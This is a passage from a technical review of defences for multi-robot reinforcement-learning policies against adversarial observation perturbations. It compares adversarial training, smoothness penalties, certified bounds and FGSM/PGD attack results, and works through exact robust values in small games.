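| Adversarial training, then fine-tuning with a smoothness penalty | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| Adversarial training, then a smoothed copy | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 |

Both successful methods lose almost no performance when there is no attack. Each setting has 30 episodes with 120 robots in total, so the difference between 95.8 and 96.7 is a single robot. Policies trained against gradient attacks also performed well under sensor noise, so robustness to one kind of observation disturbance carried over to the other.

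A certificate can be a misleading measure of performance. The smoothed copy had the largest average certified radius of the five methods that Ahmed compared, 0.207, but even with true observations it failed to bring more than 40% of the robots to their goals. It had learned from states that the original policy visited, and its own mistakes led it into other states.

It is less clear how much the smoothness penalty itself contributes, because the fine-tuned policies also trained for another 50,000 steps, with a larger share of attacked observations and more encouragement to explore. A control run with these changes but no penalty would have isolated its effect. Three fine-tuning runs had lowest scores of 72.5, 75.8 and 84.2, all above the 59.2 of adversarial training, but they all started from the same adversarially trained policy.

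A further check exposes a problem with the attacks. PGD is usually a stronger attack than FGSM. Ahmed gave it five random starting points and kept the lowest success rate:

| Training | PGD, limit 0.2 | PGD, limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Adversarial training | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| With smoothness penalty | 82.5 | 75.8 |

The ranking of the methods stayed the same, which Ahmed finds reassuring. But the paper attributes ordinary PPO's 2.5% to FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.2. If that is right, FGSM did far more damage than five attempts at PGD, a more thorough attack, within the same limit. The PGD scores would then be very loose upper bounds on worst-case performance, and couldn't confirm how well the defended policies would hold up.

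One possible explanation is that both attacks target the robot's next action rather than its progress toward the goal. A robot that wanders may still reach its goal, but not if it makes the same mistake at every step. *SAJA* (2025), which presents a one-step attack on teams, acknowledges that such attacks can miss long-term traps. Ahmed does not claim to have measured the worst case.

An ideal defence would cancel the gradient attacks completely, because each robot's observation is a list of zeros and ones. With a limit of 0.2, an attacker can raise a 0 to at most 0.2 and lower a 1 to no lower than 0.8. Rounding every entry to the nearest whole number therefore recovers the true observation, and the same works for any limit below 0.5. Ordinary PPO with this rounding step would keep its full 95.8% under every such attack.

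Ahmed rules out any processing between the sensor and the policy, so the study could not use rounding. But the calculation shows that in the gradient part of the test, the attacker never hides any information. All the lost success there comes from the network's reaction to fractional inputs that it would never otherwise see. The trade-offs between states in Game A, which no amount of training can remove, don't arise here. Some of the sensor noise, however, can turn a 0 into a 1, and rounding would not repair that.

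### Comparisons with an exact answer

None of these studies calculates a trained team's exact worst-case value or aims to compare a learned policy with an exact robust agent policy. A certified lower bound would at least place the worst-case value between two numbers. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) seeks such bounds and classifies adversarial training as an empirical defence.

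He and colleagues' test of RMAQ, their table-based algorithm, is small enough for us to make the comparison ourselves. The two agents should match in $s_0$ and differ in $s_1$, and each reward switches the state. As in Game A, the adversaries may show either state, so no memoryless policy has a better guarantee than the best blind one. If a blind team's actions match with probability $q$ and both starting states are equally likely, the value equations give

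$$F=0.5+198\,q(1-q).$$

The worst-case expected value is highest at $q=0.5$, where it equals 50, so the exact robust agent policy is to flip fair coins. RMAQ's values settled at 49.99, very close to the correct value in this game, although its convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Game A starting in $s_2$ would be a harder test, because an algorithm can get stuck choosing actions by coin flip unless it changes both agents' policies together. Han and colleagues use this case to illustrate a robust agent policy, but they test RMA3C only in particle worlds, where nobody knows the best achievable score.
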